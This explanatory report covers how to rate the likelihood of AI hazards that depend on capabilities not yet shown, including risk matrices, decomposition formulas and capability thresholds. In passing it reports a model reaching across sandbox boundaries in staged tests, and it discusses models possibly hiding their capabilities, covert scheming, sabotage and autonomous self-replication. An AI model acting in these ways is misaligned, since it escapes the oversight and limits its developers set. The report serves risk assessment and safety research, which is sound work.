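# Rating the likelihood of AI hazards that depend on capabilities not yet demonstrated

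## What a likelihood rating is, and why a missing capability upsets it

A likelihood rating is an assessor's judgement of how likely a source of danger is to cause harm within a stated period. Engineers, insurers and governments have long used such ratings to decide which dangers should get money and attention first. Developers of artificial intelligence, and the officials who oversee them, now need them for AI systems. Some of the gravest dangers are hard to rate because the harm depends on a capability that no AI system has yet demonstrated, so the assessor must judge the likelihood of an event whose precondition may not exist.

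Demand for likelihood ratings is growing faster than the means of producing them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatory companies to model systemic risks, but finds that most public attempts at estimation stop at measuring what models can do. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, not an estimate itself, because it does not measure harm or likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and address narrower systems.

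### The risk matrix

Safety engineers call a source of possible harm a hazard. This report covers hazards that exist only if an AI system has a certain capability. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Touzet and colleagues also cite an older definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), which has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences.

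A risk matrix is a grid that ranks hazards by likelihood and severity. The assessor first describes the scenario, then puts it in a likelihood category, which is a verbal or numerical band such as "remote" or "1 to 10%", and in a severity category. The cell where the two meet gives the rank. A simple matrix might look like this:

| Likelihood over five years | Minor harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
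|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (over 50%) | Medium | High | Extreme |
| Possible (10 to 50%) | Medium | High | Extreme |
| Unlikely (1 to 10%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Remote (under 1%) | Low | Low | Medium |

The United Kingdom's National Risk Register uses a grid of this kind, with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other, to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. Touzet and colleagues call the method semi-quantitative because it attaches numbers to otherwise qualitative judgements.

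The bands make hazards easy to compare, but they lose information. In the grid above, a catastrophic hazard at 0.8% ranks as medium and one at 1.2% as high. A catastrophic hazard at 9% shares a cell with the one at 1.2%, despite being more than seven times as likely. The band can also depend on how far ahead the assessor looks, because a steady 2% chance each year grows to about 18% over ten years. A rating means little without a stated period and a clear definition of what would count as the harm.

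The likelihood rating also affects later stages of risk management. Ziosi and colleagues divide the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Assessors judge likelihood and severity during analysis. During evaluation, decision-makers decide whether the risk is acceptable, usually with the help of the analysts' ratings. If a rating is little better than a guess, their decision rests partly on that guess.

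### Where the ratings normally come from

For familiar hazards, raters can base the likelihood category on evidence, ideally a failure record. If a type of pump has failed four times in 2,000 pump-years of service, an engineer can start from a failure rate of 0.2% a year.

Where no such record exists, repeated tests can stand in for it. Suppose a part survives *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure are decent evidence that the failure rate is under 1%, provided the trials resemble real use.

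A third source is a reference class, a group of past cases that the assessor considers similar enough to supply a starting frequency. An insurer who has never met a particular driver still knows how often drivers of that age crash. The weakness of this method is that the estimate depends on which class the assessor chooses. The same driver also belongs to the classes of people who own the same model of car and people who drive at night for a living, and each class has its own crash rate.

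Engineers can also estimate the likelihood of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps, finding a failure rate for each step, and combining the rates. This works when the parts have records of their own and the engineers understand how the parts interact. Both are mostly missing for advanced AI models. Touzet and colleagues write that developers grow these systems by optimisation on data and have no complete blueprint of the internal logic from which to predict behaviour.

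Even in aviation, tests provide only part of the evidence for safety. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who write from the field of safety assurance, argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions taken throughout its development, not because it did not crash in testing. They criticise much recent work on safety arguments for AI models for basing the case for release on the developer's failure to find a problem at the end. Likewise, a clean test supports a low likelihood rating much better when an independent understanding of the system already suggests that the hazard is unlikely.

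### Frequency and credence

"Probability" can mean a frequency or a degree of belief, and a risk matrix does not show which one the assessor means. A frequency is the share of cases in which an event occurs over a long run of similar cases. The pump's 0.2% is a frequency, and anyone with the maintenance logs can check it. A degree of belief is called a credence. An assessor with a 5% credence in an event would consider five pence a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if the event happens. Credences can apply to events that will happen once or never, for which no long run exists.

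A sensible engineer's credence that a given pump will fail follows the known frequency of failure. A hazard without precedent has no such frequency, so its rating can only express credence. The number is still not arbitrary, because credences have to be consistent with one another and should change when evidence comes in. They can also be checked for calibration over many judgements: of all the events to which an assessor gave 10%, about one in ten should occur.

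Calibration is a weak check on small probabilities. Suppose an assessor gives 1% to each of 100 independent hazards and none of them happens. That outcome had a 37% chance if the true probability of each hazard was 1%, and a 90% chance if it was 0.1%. The result therefore favours the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1, even though the two figures can put a catastrophic hazard in different rows of the matrix. For AI catastrophes, assessors don't have even 100 independent cases to check their ratings against.

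Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, recently changed a rating that can only be a credence. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". On its Transparency Hub, a collection of model summaries, Anthropic (2026) explains that newly disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. The estimate rose without any change in the number of catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, grades its main claims in similar words, for instance calling models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Such verbal grades don't suggest more precision than they have, but two readers may attach quite different numbers to "unlikely".

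### Two hazards without a failure record

Two hazards recur in this subject. One is AI help to people seeking weapons, here chiefly chemical and biological ones. The question is whether a model gives such people uplift, meaning a gain in their chance of completing the task that comes from having the AI system's help. The other is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without permission. They differ in who does the harm. Weapons help needs a person with bad intentions and access to the model. Autonomous replication needs a model that can do it and that also has the propensity, a tendency to take a harmful action of its own accord when it is able to. (A person could also set a model on that course deliberately.)

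Neither hazard has a failure record that could be used to assign a likelihood category. No documented chemical or biological attack is known to have succeeded because of an AI system's help. People have sought chemical or biological weapons before, but almost all of them worked without capable AI. Their history may help in estimating how many people want such weapons, but not how many more would succeed with a capability that no model has shown, which is what the rating depends on.

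There is no comparable history for replication, only tests of the capabilities it would require and of related behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, a Claude model playing the investigator built scenarios designed to tempt another model, Claude Opus 5.5, into crossing the limits of a sandbox, a walled-off computer environment. Opus 5.5 attempted to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these as low in severity because the model reached across a weak barrier without altering anything, went no further when it met a stronger one, and reported what it had done. The 1.5% is a measured frequency of small trespasses in staged settings, but there is no known way to convert it into the chance that a model would copy itself and persist in the world.

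A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which failure was possible. If a hazard depends on a capability that AI systems have lacked so far, there have been no such occasions, and millions of hours of use without a disaster amount to zero failures in zero trials. That record is not evidence that the hazard is unlikely, because we would expect the same record whether the capability will prove harmless or disastrous when it arrives. The record is some evidence if the capability was in fact present for part of that time, which depends on what "not yet demonstrated" means in the particular case.

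### Three meanings of "not yet demonstrated"

The plainest meaning of "not yet demonstrated" is that no existing model has the capability, however hard anyone tries to elicit it. The likelihood of harm today is then zero, and the rating for the next five years depends on whether and when the capability appears.

A capability may also be present but undetected. How well a model does in a test depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools or further training to bring out its best performance. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting and the tools and other software around them, and they count this among the obstacles to anticipating misuse. A test that used poor prompts or lacked the right tools may therefore miss an ability that a patient user finds later. A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's August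 report lists as one of its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. If a capability is present but undetected, the hazard already exists, and forecasting the next generation of models would not address it.

Or the capability exists, and somebody has seen it, but only in a model that the developer has not released. Here it is undemonstrated to the public and to most outside assessors, while the developer's own staff may know a good deal about it. Such gaps between internal and public models do occur. Anthropic's August report covers unreleased models, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review titled *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), picks out two internal ones, of which one was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then the company's leading named model. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described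 a striking leap in benchmark scores in a model that only a limited set of partners could use. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

Keeping a model inside the company prevents most would-be weapon makers from using it, unless someone steals it or an insider misuses it. It does much less to prevent autonomous replication, which could begin on the developer's own computers before any customer had seen the model. An outside assessor who rates both hazards "remote" because no public model has the required capability may be right about weapons for the coming months but badly out of date on replication.

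The meanings can also overlap, as Anthropic's position in late 2026 shows. The company has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, levels of ability at which it has committed to stronger precautions. The lower, CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. The higher, CB-2, concerns developing novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company based the CB-2 judgement partly on expert testing, in which the model struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that non-expert users did not notice.

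For the lower threshold, CB-1, Anthropic acts as though the capability were present without having settled whether it is. Writing about Claude Mythos 5.1, a model of similar ability, the company says it is hard to state with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, and that it assigns the status conservatively. Its next leading model, Claude Mythos 5.2, followed on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic judged that this model had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but was not convinced that the company's method would catch a sudden increase in ability before it mattered.

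### Four answers, and what divides them

Assessors have four main ways to handle a hazard that depends on a capability not yet demonstrated. They can estimate the chance of emergence (the first appearance of the capability in some model, at a level that matters) and multiply it by the chance of harm once the capability exists. They can leave the chance of emergence unestimated, set a capability threshold, and plan what the developer must do when a model crosses it. They can give a probability range, such as 0.1% to 10%, instead of a single category. Or they can use scenarios instead of numbers and look for precautions that would work in several of them.

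Much of the disagreement between these answers is about evidence. Multiplication works only if forecasters can predict emergence at least roughly and have some way to estimate conditional misuse, the chance that people use a capability to cause the harm, given that it exists and they can reach it. Thresholds depend less on forecasting and more on testing. If a failed test is weak evidence of what a model can really do, a developer may pass its own threshold without noticing. A range is informative only if the evidence rules something out, since "between 0 and 100%" is true of any hazard. The case for scenarios is stronger if past numerical judgements about unprecedented technologies have turned out badly, and there are enough such judgements, from nuclear weapons to spacecraft, to check. There is also the practical question of whether the four answers, applied to the same hazard, would lead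 a developer or a regulator to do anything different.

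## Multiplying the chance of emergence by the chance of harm

Multiplication replaces one hard question with two smaller ones, which are how likely the capability is to emerge within the period and how likely harm is if it does. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) divide the second question again. They multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. The same approach works for a model that acts of its own accord, with the model's propensity in place of misuse. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) apply a similar structure to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They multiply the chance that the model can scheme, the chance that it will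 if it can, and the chance of an unacceptable outcome if it does. They expect current methods to produce miscalibrated numbers, but still find the structure useful for reasoning.

### The case for splitting

SaferAI, the research organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' paper on risk modelling, has published some of the most detailed models of this kind for AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give SaferAI's reasons for splitting the estimate into narrower questions. A broad question makes an expert weigh many things at once, which lowers accuracy. A narrow question is easier to answer and can go to someone who knows the subject. A researcher who follows benchmark scores may have a good idea of when models will be able to help with a difficult laboratory task, but no idea how many people would want that help. A specialist in terrorism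 may know more about the demand than about the models, so if each of them rates the whole hazard, much of each rating is guesswork.

Splitting the estimate also shows what people disagree about. Suppose one assessor rates a hazard at 1% and another at 5%. From the totals alone, they cannot tell whether they differ over the pace of AI progress or over human behaviour, so they do not know which evidence might settle their disagreement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply SaferAI's method to cyber attacks and hope that publishing detailed numbers will let experts find exactly where they disagree. Splitting can also reveal accidental agreement. Two assessors may both arrive at 3%, one because the capability seems close but unlikely to be misused, the other because it seems distant but very dangerous. Their ratings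 would diverge as soon as the capability appeared.

This method also makes it easier to take account of new evidence. When an AI model passes a test that earlier models failed, the assessor can raise the chance of emergence and leave the estimate of harm alone. Touzet and colleagues favour Bayesian networks for this purpose. These are diagrams of linked events, each with its own table of probabilities, so an assessor can change one table and recalculate the total. Numerical predictions are also much easier to refute than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not change, its builders know that it needs fixing.

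An assessor who rates the hazard as a whole can also assume, without noticing, that a capability absent today will never emerge. Estimating the chance of emergence separately requires the assessor to state a probability, and zero would be hard to defend for most of the capabilities in question.

### The formula

Let *H* be the event that the harm occurs within the period, and *C* the event that the capability emerges within it. Either *C* happens or it does not, so the chance of harm is the sum of two parts:

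P(H) = P(H and C) + P(H and not-C)

The expression P(H | C) means the probability of *H* given *C*. By definition it equals P(H and C) divided by P(C), so P(H and C) is P(C) × P(H | C). The same step works for the other part, which gives the full formula:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not-C) × P(H | not-C)

This formula holds for any two events, so it does not assume that emergence and harm are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about a similar split, in which the first event is a catastrophe and the second is human extinction or a comparable loss. The formula does require P(H | C) to be conditional, meaning that it must be estimated for a world in which the capability has arrived.

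Wisakanto and colleagues' three-factor product corresponds to the first term only. That is enough for some hazards, such as autonomous replication, where the second term is close to zero because a model that cannot copy itself to other computers will not do so. It is not enough for weapons, because people have carried out chemical and biological attacks without AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows assessors to drop the corresponding term only if they explicitly assume that its probability is zero.

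Keeping both terms also lets raters calculate how much the capability adds to the probability of harm. Subtracting P(H | not-C) from both sides of the formula leaves P(C) × [P(H | C) − P(H | not-C)] on the right. If harm is just as likely without the capability, the added probability is zero, however likely the capability is to emerge.

A capability can also arrive by degrees. An assessor can then set out several conditions, such as "no help", "some help" and "expert help", estimate the harm under each, and weight each estimate by the chance of its condition. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, a 1997 paper on this general method, examines how the number of conditions affects the forecast's precision.

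### Adding time

The formula so far accounts for whether the capability emerges during the period, but not when. A rating should reflect the timing too, because a capability that arrives in the first month exposes the world to the hazard for much longer than one that arrives in the last.

This example uses a hazard with invented numbers. The harm has a 0.2% chance of occurring in any year without the capability and a 2% chance in any year with it. If the capability has not yet arrived, it has a 25% chance of arriving at the start of each year, and once it arrives it stays. The assessor wants to know the chance that the harm occurs at least once in three years.

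There are four cases, depending on when the capability arrives. If it arrives at once, the annual chance of harm is 2% for all three years, and the total chance is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If it arrives a year later, the annual chance is 0.2% in the first year and 2% in the next two, and the total is 1 − 0.998 × 0.98², or about 4.2%. The other two cases are calculated the same way.

| Capability arrives | Chance of this case | Chance of harm in this case | Contribution to the total |
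|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of year 1 | 25.0% | 5.88% | 1.47% |
| At the start of year 2 | 18.8% | 4.15% | 0.78% |
| At the start of year 3 | 14.1% | 2.39% | 0.34% |
| Not within three years | 42.2% | 0.60% | 0.25% |
| **All cases** | **100%** | | **2.84%** |

The three-year risk is about 2.8%. Just over half of it comes from the case in which the capability arrives immediately, although that case has only a one-in-four chance. An assessor who ignored timing would combine the 58% chance that the capability arrives at some point with the full 5.9%, and overestimate the risk at about 3.7%.

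Assuming that a capability absent today will stay absent is a much larger error. It gives a risk of 0.6%, less than a quarter of the better estimate. On a matrix that applies the earlier bands to three years, accepting that the capability might arrive would alone move a catastrophic hazard from "remote" likelihood and medium risk to "unlikely" and high risk.

The 25% arrival rate is uncertain. At 5% a year the three-year risk is 1.1%, and at 60% it is 4.8%. An assessor unwilling to choose one rate could report that range. With the two harm rates fixed, opinions about AI progress can only move the estimate between 0.6%, if the capability is certain never to arrive, and 5.9%, if it is certain to arrive tomorrow.

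### SaferAI's models

SaferAI's procedure has six steps. Modellers first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small, representative set. They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They divide the chance of success further into stages of the attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

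Next they estimate all of these quantities for a baseline world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. They pick benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that indicate how capable a model is at the relevant work. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of yearly damage.

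In seven of the cyber study's nine such models, the best AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. A hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in the chosen benchmarks raised it significantly further. No single factor dominated, as AI increased the number of attacks in some scenarios and the success or damage of each attack in others. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and present them mainly for other experts to criticise.

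The baseline corresponds to P(H | not-C) in the formula, and the estimates for more capable systems correspond to P(H | C) at different levels of *C*. The models do not estimate P(C), the chance that a system of a given ability will exist by a given date. The bioterrorism model from GovAI, a research organisation, also assumes a capability and does not estimate P(C). A rating for the next three years therefore requires a separate forecast of AI progress. SaferAI's approach is still forward-looking in one sense, because an assessor can read off the estimated risk as soon as a new model's benchmark score comes out.

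Cyber crime is also a comparatively easy place to begin, because there are many past attacks from which to estimate a baseline and AI is already affecting the risk. The methodology paper says the same steps should work for biological weapons and loss of control, but reports in-depth testing only for cyber offence. It also notes that specialists who understand both biology and AI may be scarcer than those who understand both cyber security and AI.

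Murray and colleagues estimate each step of an attack on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded. To simplify their models, they treat several other quantities as independent. For example, they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although they acknowledge that more people might try an attack that is more likely to work. An invented example shows how this can change the estimate. Suppose it is equally likely that 10 groups attack with a 10% chance of success each, or that 30 groups attack with a 30% chance each. The expected number of successes is one in the first case and nine in the second, so five on average. Multiplying the average number of groups, 20, by the average chance, 20%, gives only four.

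### Long chains of steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

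Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into many stages, multiplies their probabilities, and trusts the small product. He traces it to three habits. People give a late stage the probability it seems to have today instead of assuming that every earlier stage has already happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages lowers the product whatever the subject. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), says that a low starting estimate for Trump may have been reasonable, but that Silver's figures for the last stages should have assumed Trump had already won the earlier ones.

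The preference for moderate numbers distorts the estimate more as the chain gets longer. If each step has a 90% chance but a cautious assessor writes 80%, the estimate is 64% instead of 81% over two steps, and 11% instead of 35% over ten.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long chain of this kind to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, and had left out other routes because they seemed far less likely than the main one. He agrees that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, and takes such predictions less seriously for that reason. But he would keep the method, because businesses often estimate what share of visitors will become customers by estimating the share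 who complete each step, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

Experiments give the method some support, but mostly on a different kind of question. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two studies in which people estimated quantities either directly or by multiplying parts. Multiplying parts improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not on six others. One early study, also described there, asked how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. The answer is a known number, whereas a capability either emerges or doesn't. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a short online review, looks for tests of multiplied probabilities on yes-or-no questions and finds only weak evidence for and against the method. It quotes a survey by Lawrence and colleagues (2006), which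 found that many proposals for splitting forecasts rested on faith that smaller judgements must be better. The survey adds that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole.

SaferAI accepts a version of this. An expert asked whether a government's hackers would get into a network can draw on a general sense of how such attempts turn out. Once modellers divide the question into specific techniques, they are bound to miss some. Experts may also picture different techniques when they answer, so their combined estimates describe no real attack. A standard way to account for causes missing from the model is to add a "leak" term. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity, which tends to lower its estimates.

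A simple check is to shorten the chain and see whether the answer changes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) builds a case for catastrophe from a series of premises and also gives a version with only three: that advanced systems become feasible to build, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and that unsafe ones disempower humanity. The short version gives about 5%, close to the result of the longer one, so the number of premises probably didn't make the estimate small. The framework from Wisakanto and colleagues guards against low estimates by keeping the highest risk estimate when assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons.

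Estimates can also err by being too high. Someone who lists ten routes to a disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5% will conclude, if the routes are independent, that the disaster has a 40% chance. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy that Yudkowsky identified.

The objection only slightly weakens the two-term formula itself, because each term contains a single multiplication and the second allows for harm that arises in other ways. The danger is mostly in estimating P(H | C), where modellers may add many steps between the capability and a disaster. It seems sensible to use few steps there and to compare the result with a direct estimate from the same experts. The experts would still have to imagine the world in which the capability has arrived, which Kaufman concedes is difficult.

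### When fast progress changes both factors

The world in which the capability emerges may differ from today's in ways that affect the harm. If AI advances quickly, the capability is likely to arrive sooner, leaving less time to build safeguards, pass laws or prepare hospitals. Competition between developers could also increase both emergence and harm, since it speeds up progress and, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes, may weaken safeguards. Emergence and harm then have a common cause, which an assessor who estimates them separately may miss.

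The running example shows the size of the error. Suppose progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, the capability has a 5% chance of arriving each year and, thanks to better preparation, a 1% yearly chance of causing harm once it arrives. If it is fast, those chances are 60% and 3%. The average harm rate is still 2%. An assessor who allows for both speeds of arrival but uses the 2% average for each gets a three-year risk of about 3.0%. Using the right harm rate for each speed gives 3.9%.

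The formula is still correct in this example, but the value used for P(H | C) is wrong. Most of the worlds in which the capability arrives within three years are fast ones, so an expert estimating P(H | C) should think mainly about those.

The example also shows an exception to the claim that a new test changes only one part of the estimate. Suppose the capability arrives at the start of the first year. This is much more likely if progress is fast, so the chance that progress is fast rises from 50% to 92%. The expected harm rate should also rise, from 2% a year to about 2.8%. An assessor who updated only the chance of emergence would still underestimate the chance of harm.

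Murray and colleagues describe two ways to model such links. The first is to add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a separate event that affects several others. The speed of AI progress could be another such cause. When nobody can identify the cause, they suggest copulas, which are mathematical functions that specify how strongly two quantities move together without changing the estimate for either one. Both methods require additional numbers, and there is little evidence for estimating them when a capability has not been demonstrated.

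The direction of the link is also uncertain, because fast progress could give defenders better tools for tasks such as detecting outbreaks or repairing software. Swapping the harm rates in the example, so that fast progress goes with 1% and slow progress with 3%, lowers the three-year risk to 1.9%. The same average figures for arrival and harm can therefore give a risk of 1.9% or 3.9%, depending on a relationship that nobody has measured.

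Errors in the estimates can also be correlated. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to this, because errors in the same direction compound instead of cancelling out. Murray and colleagues identify weak elicitation as a likely source of correlated errors in AI risk estimates. SaferAI's risk models all use test results as inputs, so weak elicitation would lower every estimate at once. The models' authors expect that the chance of weak elicitation, if added as a parameter, would matter more than any other.

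## Setting a capability threshold and planning for its crossing

An assessor can prepare for a hazard without estimating how likely the capability behind it is to emerge. The assessor names the capability. The developer tests each new model for it, having committed in advance to add safeguards or stop if a test finds it. This makes forecasts of emergence less important, but judgements of likelihood still affect which capabilities get a threshold and where it is set.

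### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy who later joined Anthropic, argued for this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if Y is not ready. In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Y includes preventing users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model.

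People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment, which is much of its appeal. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the promise to impose little burden, because its condition won't be met for a long time, while someone who expects the capability next year gets a plan for the case that worries them. Developers also don't have to hold back models that turn out to be harmless. Karnofsky acknowledged that the tests were immature and that voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them.

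In the formula from the previous section, an if-then commitment lowers P(H | C), the chance of harm once the capability exists, but does not change P(C). This can make forecasts of the capability's arrival much less important. In the running example, the three-year risk was 1.1% if the capability had a 5% chance of arriving each year, and 4.8% if it had a 60% chance. Suppose safeguards cut the yearly chance of harm after arrival from 2% to 0.4%. The two estimates become about 0.7% and 1.1%, so assessors who disagree about when the capability will arrive would disagree much less about the risk. The calculation assumes that the developer notices the capability as soon as it arrives and has working safeguards ready. Safeguards take time to build, so even a developer that chooses not to forecast the capability's arrival must decide when to start building them.

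### Where to put the threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold limits the computation used in training. This is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only to select models for closer study. A capability threshold limits what a model is able to do, which is a better indicator. A risk threshold limits the risk of harm directly, for example by requiring that a model add no more than a stated amount to the chance of a major cyber attack.

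Other industries use risk thresholds directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For each year a plant operates, British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for risk thresholds to be used directly. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

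Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator will accept an AI capability that adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. In the running example, the capability raises that chance from 0.2% to 2%, or by 1.8 points. It therefore needs a threshold, and the safeguards have to remove about 94% of the added risk. The calculation uses the chance of harm after the capability emerges, not the chance that it emerges. If the chance of harm were really 0.25% a year rather than 2%, the capability would add only 0.05 points and would need no safeguards under this rule.

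Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the capability threshold but not determine it. A stated limit on risk makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a model's results, that the risk was acceptable all along. But if the estimate alone determined the threshold, the company would benefit from producing a low estimate. A company that chose both the limit and the estimate could justify releasing almost any model. Setting the limit also involves value judgements, such as how to weigh benefits against harms, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make those judgements.

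### How engineers treat software

Engineers already have ways to manage hazards when they cannot estimate the probability of a failure. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, describes the probability of harm as the product of P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm. For a drug pump, P1 might be the chance that a patient receives an overdose, and P2 the chance that the overdose injures the patient.

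P1 is hard to estimate for software faults. Software fails when particular conditions expose a mistake in its design, rather than by wearing out as a valve does, and engineers have no agreed method for calculating how often that will happen. IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, therefore requires manufacturers to assume a failure probability of 1 when they assign software to a safety class. The class then depends on how bad the resulting injury could be and on any protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the flow of the drug. This assumption prevents manufacturers from lowering the safety class on the basis of a probability that nobody can justify, and it is not a prediction that every pump will fail.

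An AI developer can make the same kind of assumption by treating a capability as present when tests can't settle the matter. Anthropic does this for CB-1, the lower of its two weapons thresholds. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. It took a similar approach to AI sabotage. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from Anthropic's decision to apply the stricter reporting standard to every leading model beyond Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability.

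Assuming that a capability is already present is easiest to justify when the capability is close. A pump has a limited number of functions that might fail, but there is no obvious limit to what a future AI system might do. A developer that assumed every possible capability was present would need safeguards against some that may be decades away, so someone must still decide which capabilities to assume.

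The assumption also reduces risk only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. The company first released models with bioweapon filters in May 2025 but did not run them on the contractors' chats until April 2026.

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, rates most hazards by severity and probability. For software, it states that the probability of failure of a single function is difficult to determine and cannot be based on historical data, so assessors instead judge how much control the software has over the hazard. The highest category covers software that controls dangerous equipment with no chance for a person or another system to intervene. Lower categories cover software that leaves time for an independent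 safety mechanism to work, and software that only supplies information for people's decisions.

The assessor combines the control category with the severity of the possible accident to get an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. If the worst outcome is catastrophic, fully autonomous software gets a 1. Its developers must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Software that only informs a human decision gets a 3 for the same outcome and needs less analysis and testing.

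This method works fairly well for autonomous replication, because an assessor can check today what a model has permission to do, which computers it can reach, and who reviews its actions. It works poorly for help with weapons, because a model that only advises a would-be attacker controls nothing and would get a low control category, even if its advice was the one thing the attacker lacked.

### How a hazard qualifies for a threshold

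The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. Two concern known and novel chemical or biological weapons. The third concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where a model might sabotage an organisation that relies on it, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research. The sabotage threshold resembles the military method because it depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have moderate ability to act independently and conceal what they do.

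Parts of these definitions are specific. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars to spend, asks whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and limits the threshold to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Other parts depend on judgements of likelihood that Anthropic does not express as probabilities. Known weapons count if they have "serious potential" for catastrophic damage, and the sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that a model could greatly raise the odds of a later catastrophe.

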